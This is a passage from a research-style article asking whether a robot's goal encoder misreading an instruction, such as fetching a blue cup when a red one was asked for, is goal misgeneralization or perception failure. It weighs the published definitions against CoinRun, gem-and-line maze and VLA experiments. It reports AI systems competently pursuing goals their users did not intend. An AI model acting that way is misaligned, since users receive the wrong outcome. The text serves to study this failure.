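# When a goal encoder misreads an instruction: goal misgeneralization or perception failure?

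## What is a goal encoder, and what happens when it misreads an instruction?

A goal encoder is the part of an AI system that turns an instruction into an internal representation of a goal. Another part, the policy, then chooses actions that fit that representation. Many robots that take spoken or written commands use one neural network to process the language and another to move the arms. If the encoder misreads a request for the red cup and produces the representation that normally stands for the blue cup, the arm may move skillfully but deliver the blue cup.

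AI safety researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The blue cup case looks like an example, but it also looks like plain mishearing, which is a much more ordinary fault. Choosing between the two descriptions takes some knowledge of how the system's parts fit together.

### From instruction to movement

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind handles one task: it takes the current state of the scene, s, as the sensors register it, and gives a probability for each possible action a, written π(a | s). A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), also takes a goal z as input, so one network can do many tasks. If the same four cups are in front of a robot arm and z changes, the arm goes to a different cup.

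The goal has to arrive in a form the network can use. A user supplies an instruction x, which is a string of words. The goal encoder e maps it to a goal encoding z = e(x), usually a vector (a list of numbers). From there the system runs in a loop: the cameras supply a fresh s, the policy picks an action from s and z, the arm moves, the scene changes, and the cycle begins again. Seen from outside, the whole thing is one function from words and scene to actions:

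Π(a | s, x) = π(a | s, e(x))

On the right-hand side, x appears only inside e, so the policy never receives the words themselves. Two instructions with the same encoding therefore produce the same behaviour in the same scene, however different they are. If the encoder encodes a request for the red cup as a request for the blue one, even a highly skilled policy cannot recover the original request.

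Training often uses one exact wording for each task, called its canonical instruction, but users phrase their requests in other ways. *RoboThink* (2026), a paper on pairing robot policies with a separate reasoning model, gives the example of a user who says "the stove needs to be on now" instead of the training instruction, "turn on the stove". Policies often misinterpret such requests.

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, describes how they operate. At each step, the model receives colour images, the instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs a chunk of actions for the next H time steps. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the model plans again. Builders usually start from a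 vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. Some add a dedicated module that decodes that model's internal features into actions, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes.

For a VLA of this kind, z = e(x) is a simplification. The language part generally takes in the camera images too, so the encoding depends on the scene as well as the words. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) write the well-behaved policy as π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))), where ℓ is the instruction, r(ℓ) is the thing it refers to, and g finds that thing in the scene. As before, the policy acts on an intermediate quantity between the words and the movement, though in many networks that quantity is hard to locate exactly.

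### A robot with a visible handover

In other machines, the design makes it obvious where the goal is encoded. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a stack of three systems running at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and the language and produces "latent goals for S1". System 1 turns those goals, together with readings from all the robot's sensors, into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 tracks the targets a thousand times a second and keeps the robot balanced. System 2 receives a command such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and the lower systems handle the footsteps and the coordination of arms and legs.

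Figure's *Helix*, the announcement of the first model in the series, gives more detail on the handover. System 2 was a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that ran seven to nine times a second. It took in camera images, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the command, and distilled them into a single vector. System 1, a little over a hundredth of the size, read the latest vector from shared memory and combined it with its own processing of the camera images. It received the command only through the vector. In the notation above, System 2 is e, the vector is z and System 1 is π. System 1 issued more than twenty motor commands for every vector System 2 produced, so a single bad vector could steer a lot of movement.

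The two systems can be seen as one or as separate, which complicates any attempt to say which half made a mistake. Figure trained them together, passing the error in the robot's movements back through the vector into System 2, and presents the result as one neural network with a single set of weights. But each half runs on its own processor, and Figure lists "separation of concerns" among the advantages because its engineers can work on one half without the other.

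Figure released the successor, Helix 2.5, in September 2026 after trying it in 30 homes that were new to the robot, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026).

The goal can be handed over in words instead of as a vector. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), an orchestrator manages the overall task and instructs a separate action model in ordinary language. Parada announced a newer model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system whose upper level searches over possible subgoals, such as "pick up spoon", and passes the best sequence to a low-level controller.

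If the orchestrator misreads an instruction and sends the action model the sentence "pick up the blue cup", a person can find the error by reading the log, without running an experiment. But the action model still has to encode that sentence, so there is a second goal encoder that can make its own errors. How much variation in wording reaches this second encoder depends on the design. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a set-up in which a high-level planner absorbs rephrasings before they reach the action module, so the paper treats its score on reworded instructions as a property of the interface, not of the low-level policy.

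### Names for what goes wrong

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in new conditions keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration. In training, a video-game agent always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran expertly to that end.

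A capability failure occurs when a system in new conditions no longer acts competently towards any goal. For example, the same game agent would have a capability failure if it got stuck or died on the way.

A perception failure is an error in how a system registers its input, in this case the instruction. If a robot's encoder confuses two colour words, that is a perception failure, even if the robot then moves well.

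Goal misgeneralization and capability failure describe what a system does once conditions have changed, while perception failure describes where in the processing an error occurs. One event could therefore be both goal misgeneralization and a perception failure, unless the published definitions rule this out. Langosco and colleagues mix the two vocabularies when they introduce the coin example, writing that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in its new position.

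The difference between a wrong goal and lost competence shows up in robots. *DeRail* (2026) compares two kinds of interference with a running policy. When the experimenters replaced the instruction, one model still grasped an object successfully, but the object belonged to a different task. When they replaced the camera images, the gripper drifted to the right and slightly downward. These runs are illustrative, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. The experimenters also changed the instruction deliberately, and the encoder may have read the new one correctly. Still, the contrast suggests how a robot moves when its goal input changes but its view of the scene does not.

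### Substituted and drifted encodings

A goal encoder misreads an instruction when its encoding does not match what the instruction asks for. Suppose an engineer records the encoding of the canonical instruction for each training task, then gives the encoder a reworded request for the red cup. If the result is the usual encoding of another task, such as fetching the blue cup, it is a substituted encoding. If it matches no training task, it is a drifted encoding.

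A substituted encoding is familiar input, so the policy should fetch the blue cup as well as it ever did. A drifted encoding is unlike the inputs the policy was trained on. The policy may still do the right task, do it badly, or do a different task, and its training doesn't guarantee which.

Evidence for substitution comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran 381 tests on a VLA called π0.5, changing the scene, the instruction or both. In 69% of the runs the robot followed a familiar behaviour: 52% replayed the original task, 15% carried out another training task, and the small remainder were hybrids. In only 4% did it move incoherently. The researchers then examined 45 runs in which a changed instruction had led the robot to carry out a different training task. For each run, they compared the internal state passed to the model's action module with the states that ten training instructions produce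 in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the task the robot carried out. A comparison of the instructions' wording alone identified that task in only 22.

This is decent evidence that the model can represent the wrong task before the arm moves. It does not quite prove that the encoder substituted one task for another, because even a drifted encoding has a nearest neighbour among the ten candidates, and that neighbour need not be a close match. The 69% also does not estimate how often paraphrasing alone leads to a misreading, because most of the tests changed the task or the scene. In tests where the instruction stayed the same and the objects had swapped places, the encoder may have had nothing to misread.

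Yin and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of paraphrasing alone in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They kept the physical tasks fixed and reworded the instructions, and the success rate of the VLA-Adapter model fell from 98% to 47%. The rewording systematically shifted the features that the language module passes on, although the right task usually remained identifiable. This fits the description of a drifted encoding, but "misreading" is a slightly awkward word for it, because an analyst with the right tools could often still work out what the user had asked for when the robot failed to act on it.

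Some wrong deliveries involve no misreading. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the instruction named one visible object, but the policies mostly picked up another, the one originally paired with that scene. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could still accurately recover the object named in the instruction. The network had encoded the instruction, but that encoding did not control the arm. An observer who sees only the wrong object in the gripper cannot distinguish this failure from a substituted encoding.

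### Four cups

In a simplified, invented example, a robot must fetch one of four cups, each a different colour. The encoder is always right when a user gives the canonical instruction for the red cup. Users then make 100 requests for the red cup in other words, and the encoder reads 60 as red and 40 as blue. Each of the 40 errors is a substituted encoding, identical to the one that an ordinary request for the blue cup produces. The policy delivers the encoded cup 95% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing.

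| Encoding | Requests | Red cup delivered | Blue cup delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 57 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue | 40 | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 38 | 5 |

In 100 runs, the user gets the right cup 57 times, a wrong, blue cup 38 times and no cup 5 times. The policy succeeds in 95% of runs when scored against the encoding, because the blue cups count as successes. The system succeeds in 57% of the same runs when scored against the request.

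Each score corresponds to a way of describing the 38 blue cups. System-level attribution treats each one as a failure of the whole system, because the user asked for red and the robot fetched blue. Module-level attribution places the fault in one part, in this case the encoder, which misread the request while the policy worked correctly.

So are the 38 blue cups goal misgeneralization, or a perception failure followed by competent work?

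From the user's side, this seems to be a clear case of goal misgeneralization. The user dealt with a single robot, which went after the wrong cup when the instruction was worded in a new way, even though its skill was intact. That is almost exactly what the term means. The encoding is also the only part of the robot that sets a goal for a particular run. If it goes wrong in new conditions while the rest works, it is hard to see what else the term could describe.

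An engineer reading the logs will be inclined to call this a perception failure instead. The policy did what its input specified 95 times in 100, and more practice at carrying cups would not make it bring a red cup when the encoder had specified a blue one. People judge each other's mistakes in a similar way. If a waiter mishears "tea" and brings an excellent coffee, we attribute the mistake to the waiter's hearing rather than to a goal of serving coffee.

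Logs do not always show which part is at fault, however. In one test, Yin and Zhang gave the robot a paraphrased instruction but replaced the language module's output with its output for the canonical instruction, changing nothing else. Success rose from 60% to 96%. Yin and Zhang blame the action policy, arguing that the task information survived the encoder and the policy then mishandled it. But the result could easily be read as evidence against the encoder, since correcting its output eliminated nearly all the failures.

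That dispute doesn't arise in the cup example, because the policy received an ordinary encoding for blue. But neither the example nor its arithmetic settles where to draw the agent boundary, which separates the agent from its environment. If only the policy counts as the agent, the encoder is part of the environment, and the agent fetched the cup its input specified. But if the agent is the whole system, including the encoder, it fetched the wrong cup 38 times.

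## Do the published definitions count a misread instruction as goal misgeneralization?

Researchers have defined goal misgeneralization in slightly different ways, and none of the main definitions mentions a goal encoder. To apply one of them to the 38 blue cups, a reader first has to decide what the policy's input is and whether to score the policy against the user's words or the encoding.

### Agents and devices

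Langosco and colleagues begin with a reward function R, which gives a number for each step an agent takes. The agent learns to maximize R in training, and then some aspect of its environment changes. Under their Definition 2.1, goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets low reward in the new environment but still behaves as if it were pursuing a goal.

To make "looks like the pursuit of a goal" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one run. Perhaps the system is an agent, which acts to maximize some reward function. Or perhaps it is a device, which follows a fixed rule for reacting to its inputs. An observer who does not know which reward function or which rule is at work can average over all the candidates:

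p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing goal R would produce trajectory τ, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d would produce it. Each η is the weight the observer gives a goal or device before watching the run. The agent mixture is the sum of p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R) over all candidate goals, and the device mixture is the corresponding sum over devices. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the agent mixture is larger than the device mixture on average over the policy's runs in the new environment. The goal that best fits a run is the one with the largest p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), because the observer's updated weight on each goal is proportional to that product.

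The mixtures come from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a paper on how to calculate when it makes sense to describe a system by its goals. One borderline case in the paper is a thermostat, because "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The paper calls the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the observer's starting weights. The calculation also assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so someone has to draw the agent boundary first.

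Langosco and colleagues tried their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated four kinds of path and computed both mixtures for each. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

| Kind of path | What happens | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
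| Goal misgeneralization | Goes to the usual place although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Starts somewhere new and moves at random unless it meets the old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust behaviour | Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation correctly separates the random path from the other three. But it gives the misgeneralizing path and the robust path the same probability of being an agent, so only the reward distinguishes them.

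This test was fairly easy because the researchers scripted the paths instead of recording a trained network, and their list of possible goals included the square that the misgeneralizing path heads for. They acknowledge that in larger environments it is hard to choose sensible weights over goals and the computation soon becomes intractable. They also write that systems made of several agents do not fit naturally into the framework, which makes it awkward to use if an encoder and a policy are treated as two agents.

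### Six steps to the blue cup

The cup robot needs only a small version of this calculation. Suppose its gripper takes six steps to the blue cup and could have moved in any of four directions at each step. An agent that pursues the blue cup and has a 90% chance of stepping correctly makes all six steps with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The observer does not know in advance which of the four cups the agent is after, so the blue cup gets a weight of 1/4:

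0.9⁶ × 1/4 ≈ 0.133

The other three cups add almost nothing to the total, provided they lie in other directions. A device that moves at random would produce the same six steps with this probability:

(1/4)⁶ ≈ 0.00024

The agent explanation is more than 500 times as probable as the random one.

These figures simplify both mixtures. *Agents and Devices* averages over every possible error rate instead of fixing it at 10%, and its device mixture includes many rules besides random movement. This matters a lot for such a short run. If the six steps go straight ahead over empty floor, the reflex "keep going while the way is clear" explains them fairly well. The paper's formulas then give 1/28 for the agent mixture and 1/84 for the device mixture, so the agent explanation is ahead by a factor of only 3. The factor rises to about 21 for a straight run of twenty steps. The wrong-cup run still looks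 goal-directed, but one short reach is weaker evidence than the simplified calculation made it seem.

This calculation doesn't use the instruction. The movements are the same whether the encoder counts as part of the agent or not, so the behaviour looks goal-directed either way, but the choice of boundary changes the reward.

In Langosco and colleagues' notation, the reward R depends only on states and actions, so the instruction has to be part of the state. With a whole-system boundary, the state contains the user's words, and delivering a blue cup when the user asked for a red one gets no reward. With a policy-only boundary, the state contains the encoding, and the same delivery gets full reward. The 38 blue cups therefore meet both conditions of the definition under the whole-system boundary, but only the goal-directedness condition under the policy-only boundary.

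A fair objection is that this judgment of the policy is too lenient. The people who trained the robot wanted it to obey instructions, and they could still score it against the user's words wherever they draw the boundary. The reward would then be low in both cases.

However, the definition also requires a change in the environment "(and therefore the distribution of observations)". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise ties the term to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training. When the encoder substitutes one encoding for another, the policy receives no such input, because the substitute is already familiar to it. The blue encoding may turn up more often than it did in training, which is a change in distribution in the strict statistical sense, but no single input is new.

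Drifted encodings make it harder to rule out goal misgeneralization in the policy, because they are new to the policy and so its own inputs have changed too. If the policy smoothly fetches a cup the user didn't ask for, the encoding specifies no task to judge the result by, which leaves only the user's request. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the policy alone could then count as a case of goal misgeneralization. If the policy fumbles instead, that is a capability failure.

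### Could the robot have fetched the red cup?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that doesn't use the mixtures and applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

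The definition does not require a model to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one, so an engineer cannot reject the label just by showing that the robot has nothing like a desire for blue cups. The definition also does not exclude errors of perception. Shah and colleagues are willing to apply the term to image classifiers, including one that seems to have detected rulers instead of tumours in photographs of skin.

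The capability condition is their main addition to Langosco and colleagues' definition. If the robot could not have fetched the red cup in the new setting, they would call the episode a capability failure, even if it fetched the blue one smoothly.

The cup robot at first appears to meet the capability requirement easily. Shah and colleagues count prompt engineering, or rewording a model's input to get better results, as a form of tuning. Giving the robot its canonical instruction is a very simple form of prompt engineering, and it works. Yin and Zhang list real pairs of instructions with the same meaning, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet" and "slide open the cabinet's center drawer". A robot that opens the drawer for one wording and fails for the other clearly has the motor skill. Its success with the canonical wording is evidence of capability, which supports classifying the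 whole system's failure as goal misgeneralization.

The definition requires the behaviour to fit "some other goal". Whether it does depends on which requests the test setting includes, and the definition leaves that choice to the person applying it. Over all 100 reworded requests, the robot delivers 57 red cups and 38 blue ones, so it does neither task well. If the setting contains only the 40 requests that the encoder misread, "fetch the blue cup" fits 38 of them. A single goal such as "fetch whichever cup the encoder names" could also fit all the requests, but this describes the fault more than it describes a goal.

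If we evaluate only the policy, the misread instruction no longer counts as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' framework. They treat learning as the search for an intended function, which maps each input to the right output. A function can return only one output for each encoding, so the policy could not have learned to satisfy both a user whose request for red was misread as blue and a user who really wanted blue. If the intended output for a blue encoding is a blue cup, the policy produced the intended output.

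### When understanding is the missing skill

On a contrary reading of the capability condition, understanding the new wording is part of the task. The user wanted a robot that could act on "the crimson one, please". If a person replaces that sentence with the canonical instruction, they have done the interpreting that the encoder was supposed to do, and the robot's success afterwards is little evidence of whether it could have interpreted the original wording itself.

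Shah and colleagues give this reading some support. In their example, an assistant books flights using three features: cost, number of stops and whether any flight is at night. They suppose that reweighting these features counts as quick tuning. The assistant is therefore capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because that would need a feature it lacks. By the same reasoning, if the cup robot's encoder has no feature that connects "crimson" with red, choosing the blue cup is a capability failure.

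Shah and colleagues take their notion of capability from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on the code-writing model Codex, which includes a condition missing from their version. The Codex researchers call a model misaligned with a user's intent if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell apart the situations in which the user wants each one. An encoder that gives "the crimson one" the encoding for blue has, on that occasion, failed to tell those situations apart.

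But in the Codex paper, "capable" also covers latent capacities, including those that light fine-tuning or "model surgery" would bring out. A robot that confuses two requests today might tell them apart after a few examples.

The Codex researchers found that Codex writes worse code after buggy examples, and they also considered whether such prompts are so unfamiliar that they leave the model unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because Codex's training data included plenty of poor code. The same explanation is quite plausible for a robot that has learned one exact sentence for each task, because almost any paraphrase is unfamiliar to it.

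*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the distinction even less clear. It discusses agents that set their own targets, and it associates goal misgeneralization with whether the targets are valid and capability failure with how competently the agent carries them out. A wrong encoding would then be a bad target, which sounds like goal misgeneralization. But the paper also points out that judging a proposed target takes capability, since the agent has to understand whether and how it could reach the target. Failing to recognize a bad target can therefore be a capability failure too.

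The contrary reading seems right that success with the canonical wording is good evidence of the robot's skill with cups but much weaker evidence of its skill with language. The robot may still have the language skill, though. A better test would be to tune the encoder on a few paraphrases and then try it on different ones. If a little tuning were enough, Shah and colleagues' definition would support calling the failure goal misgeneralization. If the encoder needed nearly as much data as it took to learn the task originally, "capability failure" would be the better name.

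Yin and Zhang come close to such a test. Their method trained only on canonical demonstrations but raised success on paraphrased instructions in all three of their VLAs. This suggests that the VLAs had a latent ability to follow paraphrases, but the method also adds a new way of extracting task information, so it may have created some of that ability as well as uncovering it.

### A stricter formal definition

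Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, needed a definition for a different purpose. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, and they prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee it. In their terms, an agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if its policy is optimal in every one of them. It goal-misgeneralizes on new conditions if:

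1. it was robustly capable in all the training conditions with respect to the training objective U, and
2. in the new conditions it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective Ũ, while its policies are very suboptimal with respect to U.

Taken literally, this definition excludes the cup robot. The robot delivers nothing in 5 runs out of 100, so unless those failures are unavoidable, its policy is not optimal for any cup. Few real robots would qualify. If "optimal" means "nearly optimal", the whole system meets the definition on the requests it misreads, because it was competent in training, is still competent at fetching blue cups, and does very badly by the user's standard. The definition does not separately require that the robot could have understood the new wording, so it gives less support to the contrary reading.

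But the definition doesn't limit what Ũ can be, so with enough ingenuity one can invent an objective that makes almost any behaviour optimal. Langosco and colleagues' mixtures partly guard against this, because an observer can give contrived goals very little weight.

For the policy-only case, Friedl and colleagues offer a relevant example of a weather-reporting system that learns its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A robustly capable system stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements. A policy with a faulty encoder is in a similar position, and one could expect it to discount the encoding too.

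Whether it should do so depends on what users ask for. If all 100 requests are for the red cup, every blue encoding is a mistake, and the best response is to fetch the red cup. If users also make 100 requests for the blue cup and the encoder reads all of them correctly, a blue encoding means blue in 100 cases out of 140. Fetching the blue cup is then the best the policy can do, even when it is scored against the user's words. The policy could therefore count as misgeneralizing only in the all-red case, where it falls well short of the optimum. Counting it as misgeneralizing there also assumes that it had some way to detect the fault. The weather system receives information that its gauge has jammed, but the policy in the cup example receives only the scene and the encoding.

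Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe how training can leave this sort of error undetected. They sort situations by whether the best behaviour for a proxy goal is also best for the true goal. For the cup robot, the true goal is to fetch the cup the user asked for, and the proxy is to fetch the cup the encoder names. These are the same cup for every canonical instruction used in training, but different cups for 40 of the 100 reworded requests. The researchers prove that if situations where the two goals conflict are rare enough in training, a policy can be close to optimal during training and still follow the proxy perfectly afterwards. A cup robot with such a policy and flawless carrying would fetch the wrong cup for about 40 of the 100 reworded requests.

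Their main results assume that the policy observes the whole situation, which for the robot would include the user's words. This assumption fits if we count the whole system, including the encoder, as the policy. They treat incomplete observation separately, where they must allow for losses that no fixed policy could avoid. This second case applies to a policy that receives only the encoding.

### Looser wordings and other names

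Outside these technical papers, the term is sometimes used much more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for cases where a model draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data". An encoder that has learned to treat "crimson" as blue easily fits this description, but so would many errors that involve no competent behaviour.

Robotics researchers use their own terms for these failures. For *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), one annotator sorted the failures of two VLAs into four kinds. When a robot picked up the wrong object, the annotator called it a perception failure if the instruction named the object directly, and a task misunderstanding if the instruction identified it by its position relative to something else. For example, bringing the blue cup is a perception failure if the user said "the red cup", but a task misunderstanding if the user said "the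 cup to the left of the plate". This rule is clear and probably useful, but it sorts errors by how the request was worded and doesn't show where in the network they arose.

*GIST-CMTF* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that use software tools, applies the term "wrong-goal execution" to a coherent and valid series of steps towards an objective the user did not intend. It attributes the problem to the agent committing too early to one reading of the request. The term describes the case of the 38 blue cups well, and we can use it without deciding whether the system was capable of understanding the request.

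The table gives the verdicts of the formal definitions on a substituted encoding, with a policy that fetches the encoded cup competently.

| Definition | Whole-system boundary | Policy-only boundary, scored against the encoding | Policy-only boundary, scored against the user's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization | Not goal misgeneralization: reward is high | Reward is low, but the policy's input is familiar, so the required shift is missing |
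| Shah and colleagues | Goal misgeneralization if light tuning would fix the misreading; otherwise capability failure | Not goal misgeneralization: the policy does the intended task | No clear verdict: one input would need two correct outputs |
| Friedl and colleagues, with "optimal" relaxed to "nearly optimal" | Goal misgeneralization | Not goal misgeneralization: the policy does well by the training objective | Depends on how often a blue encoding really means blue |

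## Do the standard examples already contain a misreading?

Goal misgeneralization became known through a handful of demonstrations, mostly in simple games. The games involve no written instructions, but the agent still has to identify its target from what it observes, and it could get this wrong. At least one of the demonstrations, a maze with a gem and a line, probably involves this kind of error. If researchers already apply the term to perception failures, the cup robot's misread instruction can't be ruled out as goal misgeneralization just because it is a perception failure.

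### The coin at the end of the level

The game with the moved coin is CoinRun, a platform game where the player must get past enemies and obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it always lay next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places within reach, the agents still dodged enemies on their way to the right-hand end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

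Agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier forum post on the same experiments, read the graph as showing that such failures had fallen to a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to collect it anywhere.

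Langosco and colleagues' remark that the agent "might not recognize the coin" suggests a perception failure. The agent may have learned to detect a coin beside a wall and missed one in the middle of the level. Or it may have detected the coin but learned to move right. The 2% result fits either account, because seeing a coin in an unusual place could teach the agent both what coins look like there and that they are worth collecting.

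Attempts to interpret the network were also inconclusive. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of what a CoinRun agent's network detects, had identified a feature that responded to coins in the ordinary game. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same method to levels with moved coins and found no feature that responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. Some features responded to coins together with buzzsaws, others to coins together with coloured ground. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the original study, pointed out in a comment that the coin feature might be less active in the new levels, which would be a perception failure, or might be just as active but contribute less to the network's estimate of future reward, which is closer to a change of goal. He guessed that both were happening.

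However, failing to notice the coin would only partly explain the agent's behavior. An agent that missed the coin could have wandered about or stopped, but this one ran to the end of the level. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the agent's score hardly changed, so something other than the coin was guiding it. In the cup example, the misreading explains both why the robot leaves the red cup and why it fetches the blue one, because its encoding stands for blue. A perception failure may be part of the explanation for CoinRun, but so is a learned tendency to go right.

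### Two modules with different targets

Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses actions, with its critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

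The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the agent reached the wall, so an agent that shared the critic's target should have stayed there or come back. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic assigned high value to the wall.

This makes it hard to blame everything on perception. Both modules receive the same features from one shared network that processes the image. A fault in that network could have affected both, but it wouldn't explain why their targets differed. The modules may need different information from an image. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in the family of games that includes CoinRun, giving the actor and critic separate networks made the actor's features more informative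 about which action the agent had taken between one moment and the next. The critic's features became less informative about this, but more informative about how successive moments were related.

The wall test also sets a precedent for the cup robot. Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch between modules and still described the agent as a whole as misgeneralizing, so tracing a failure to one module does not automatically rule out misgeneralization. The precedent is not very close, though, because the actor doesn't use the critic to choose an action, whereas the cup robot's policy depends on the goal encoder in every run.

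### Gem or line?

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether the goal was the colour or the shape. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The mouse went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted lines and not gems.

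The mouse may often have had no choice between the line and the gem, because it could not see both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. This made the line disappear completely in about half the mazes, and the gem in only about a fifth.

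A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the two disappearances were independent, they would produce these proportions:

| Visible to the mouse | Share of mazes | Gem reached by a mouse with no colour preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gem only | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 20% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 65% |

The last column assumes the mouse heads for whatever it can see and otherwise reaches either object by chance. Such a mouse would get the gem about 65% of the time without preferring yellow to red. Invisible lines could therefore explain a good part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

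Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, whose objects were still recognizable after the shrinking, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many chose it.

The way the agent receives colour seems to explain this behaviour. Each image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. A pure red line on a black background doesn't show up in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid can find only the yellow gem. Its apparent preference for colour over shape would then be an inability to detect the red line.

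If this is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, although the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line, which shows up in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. But these agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

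Still, "perception failure" describes this example better than it describes any other standard example. The agent misses an object because of how it processes the image, then travels efficiently to another. Trained agents in the simpler maze typically took 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek nevertheless call the behaviour goal misgeneralization and trace it to the choice of colour channel, without treating the two descriptions as competing.

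Not all such preferences seem to be blind spots in one colour channel. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* covers 108 agents trained in similar mazes, for which shape generally mattered more than colour. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score, and these scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 90% of the remaining pairs. Such an orderly ranking could reflect what the agent is pursuing, but it could also come from a detector that responds more strongly to some objects than to others.

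### Following the wrong partner

The standard example closest to a misread instruction comes from a three-dimensional game. The player has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order, gaining a point for each correct visit and losing one for each wrong one. The game doesn't reveal the order. With n spheres, a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres, because an order and its reverse both count as correct.

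In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to learn the order by watching a partner that already knew it. The partner sometimes disappeared during a run, so the agent also had to remember it. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, condensed the agent's observations into a vector that the researchers call the "belief". A separate module chose actions from that vector. The belief therefore serves roughly as a goal encoding, although it also holds other information, such as where the partner is.

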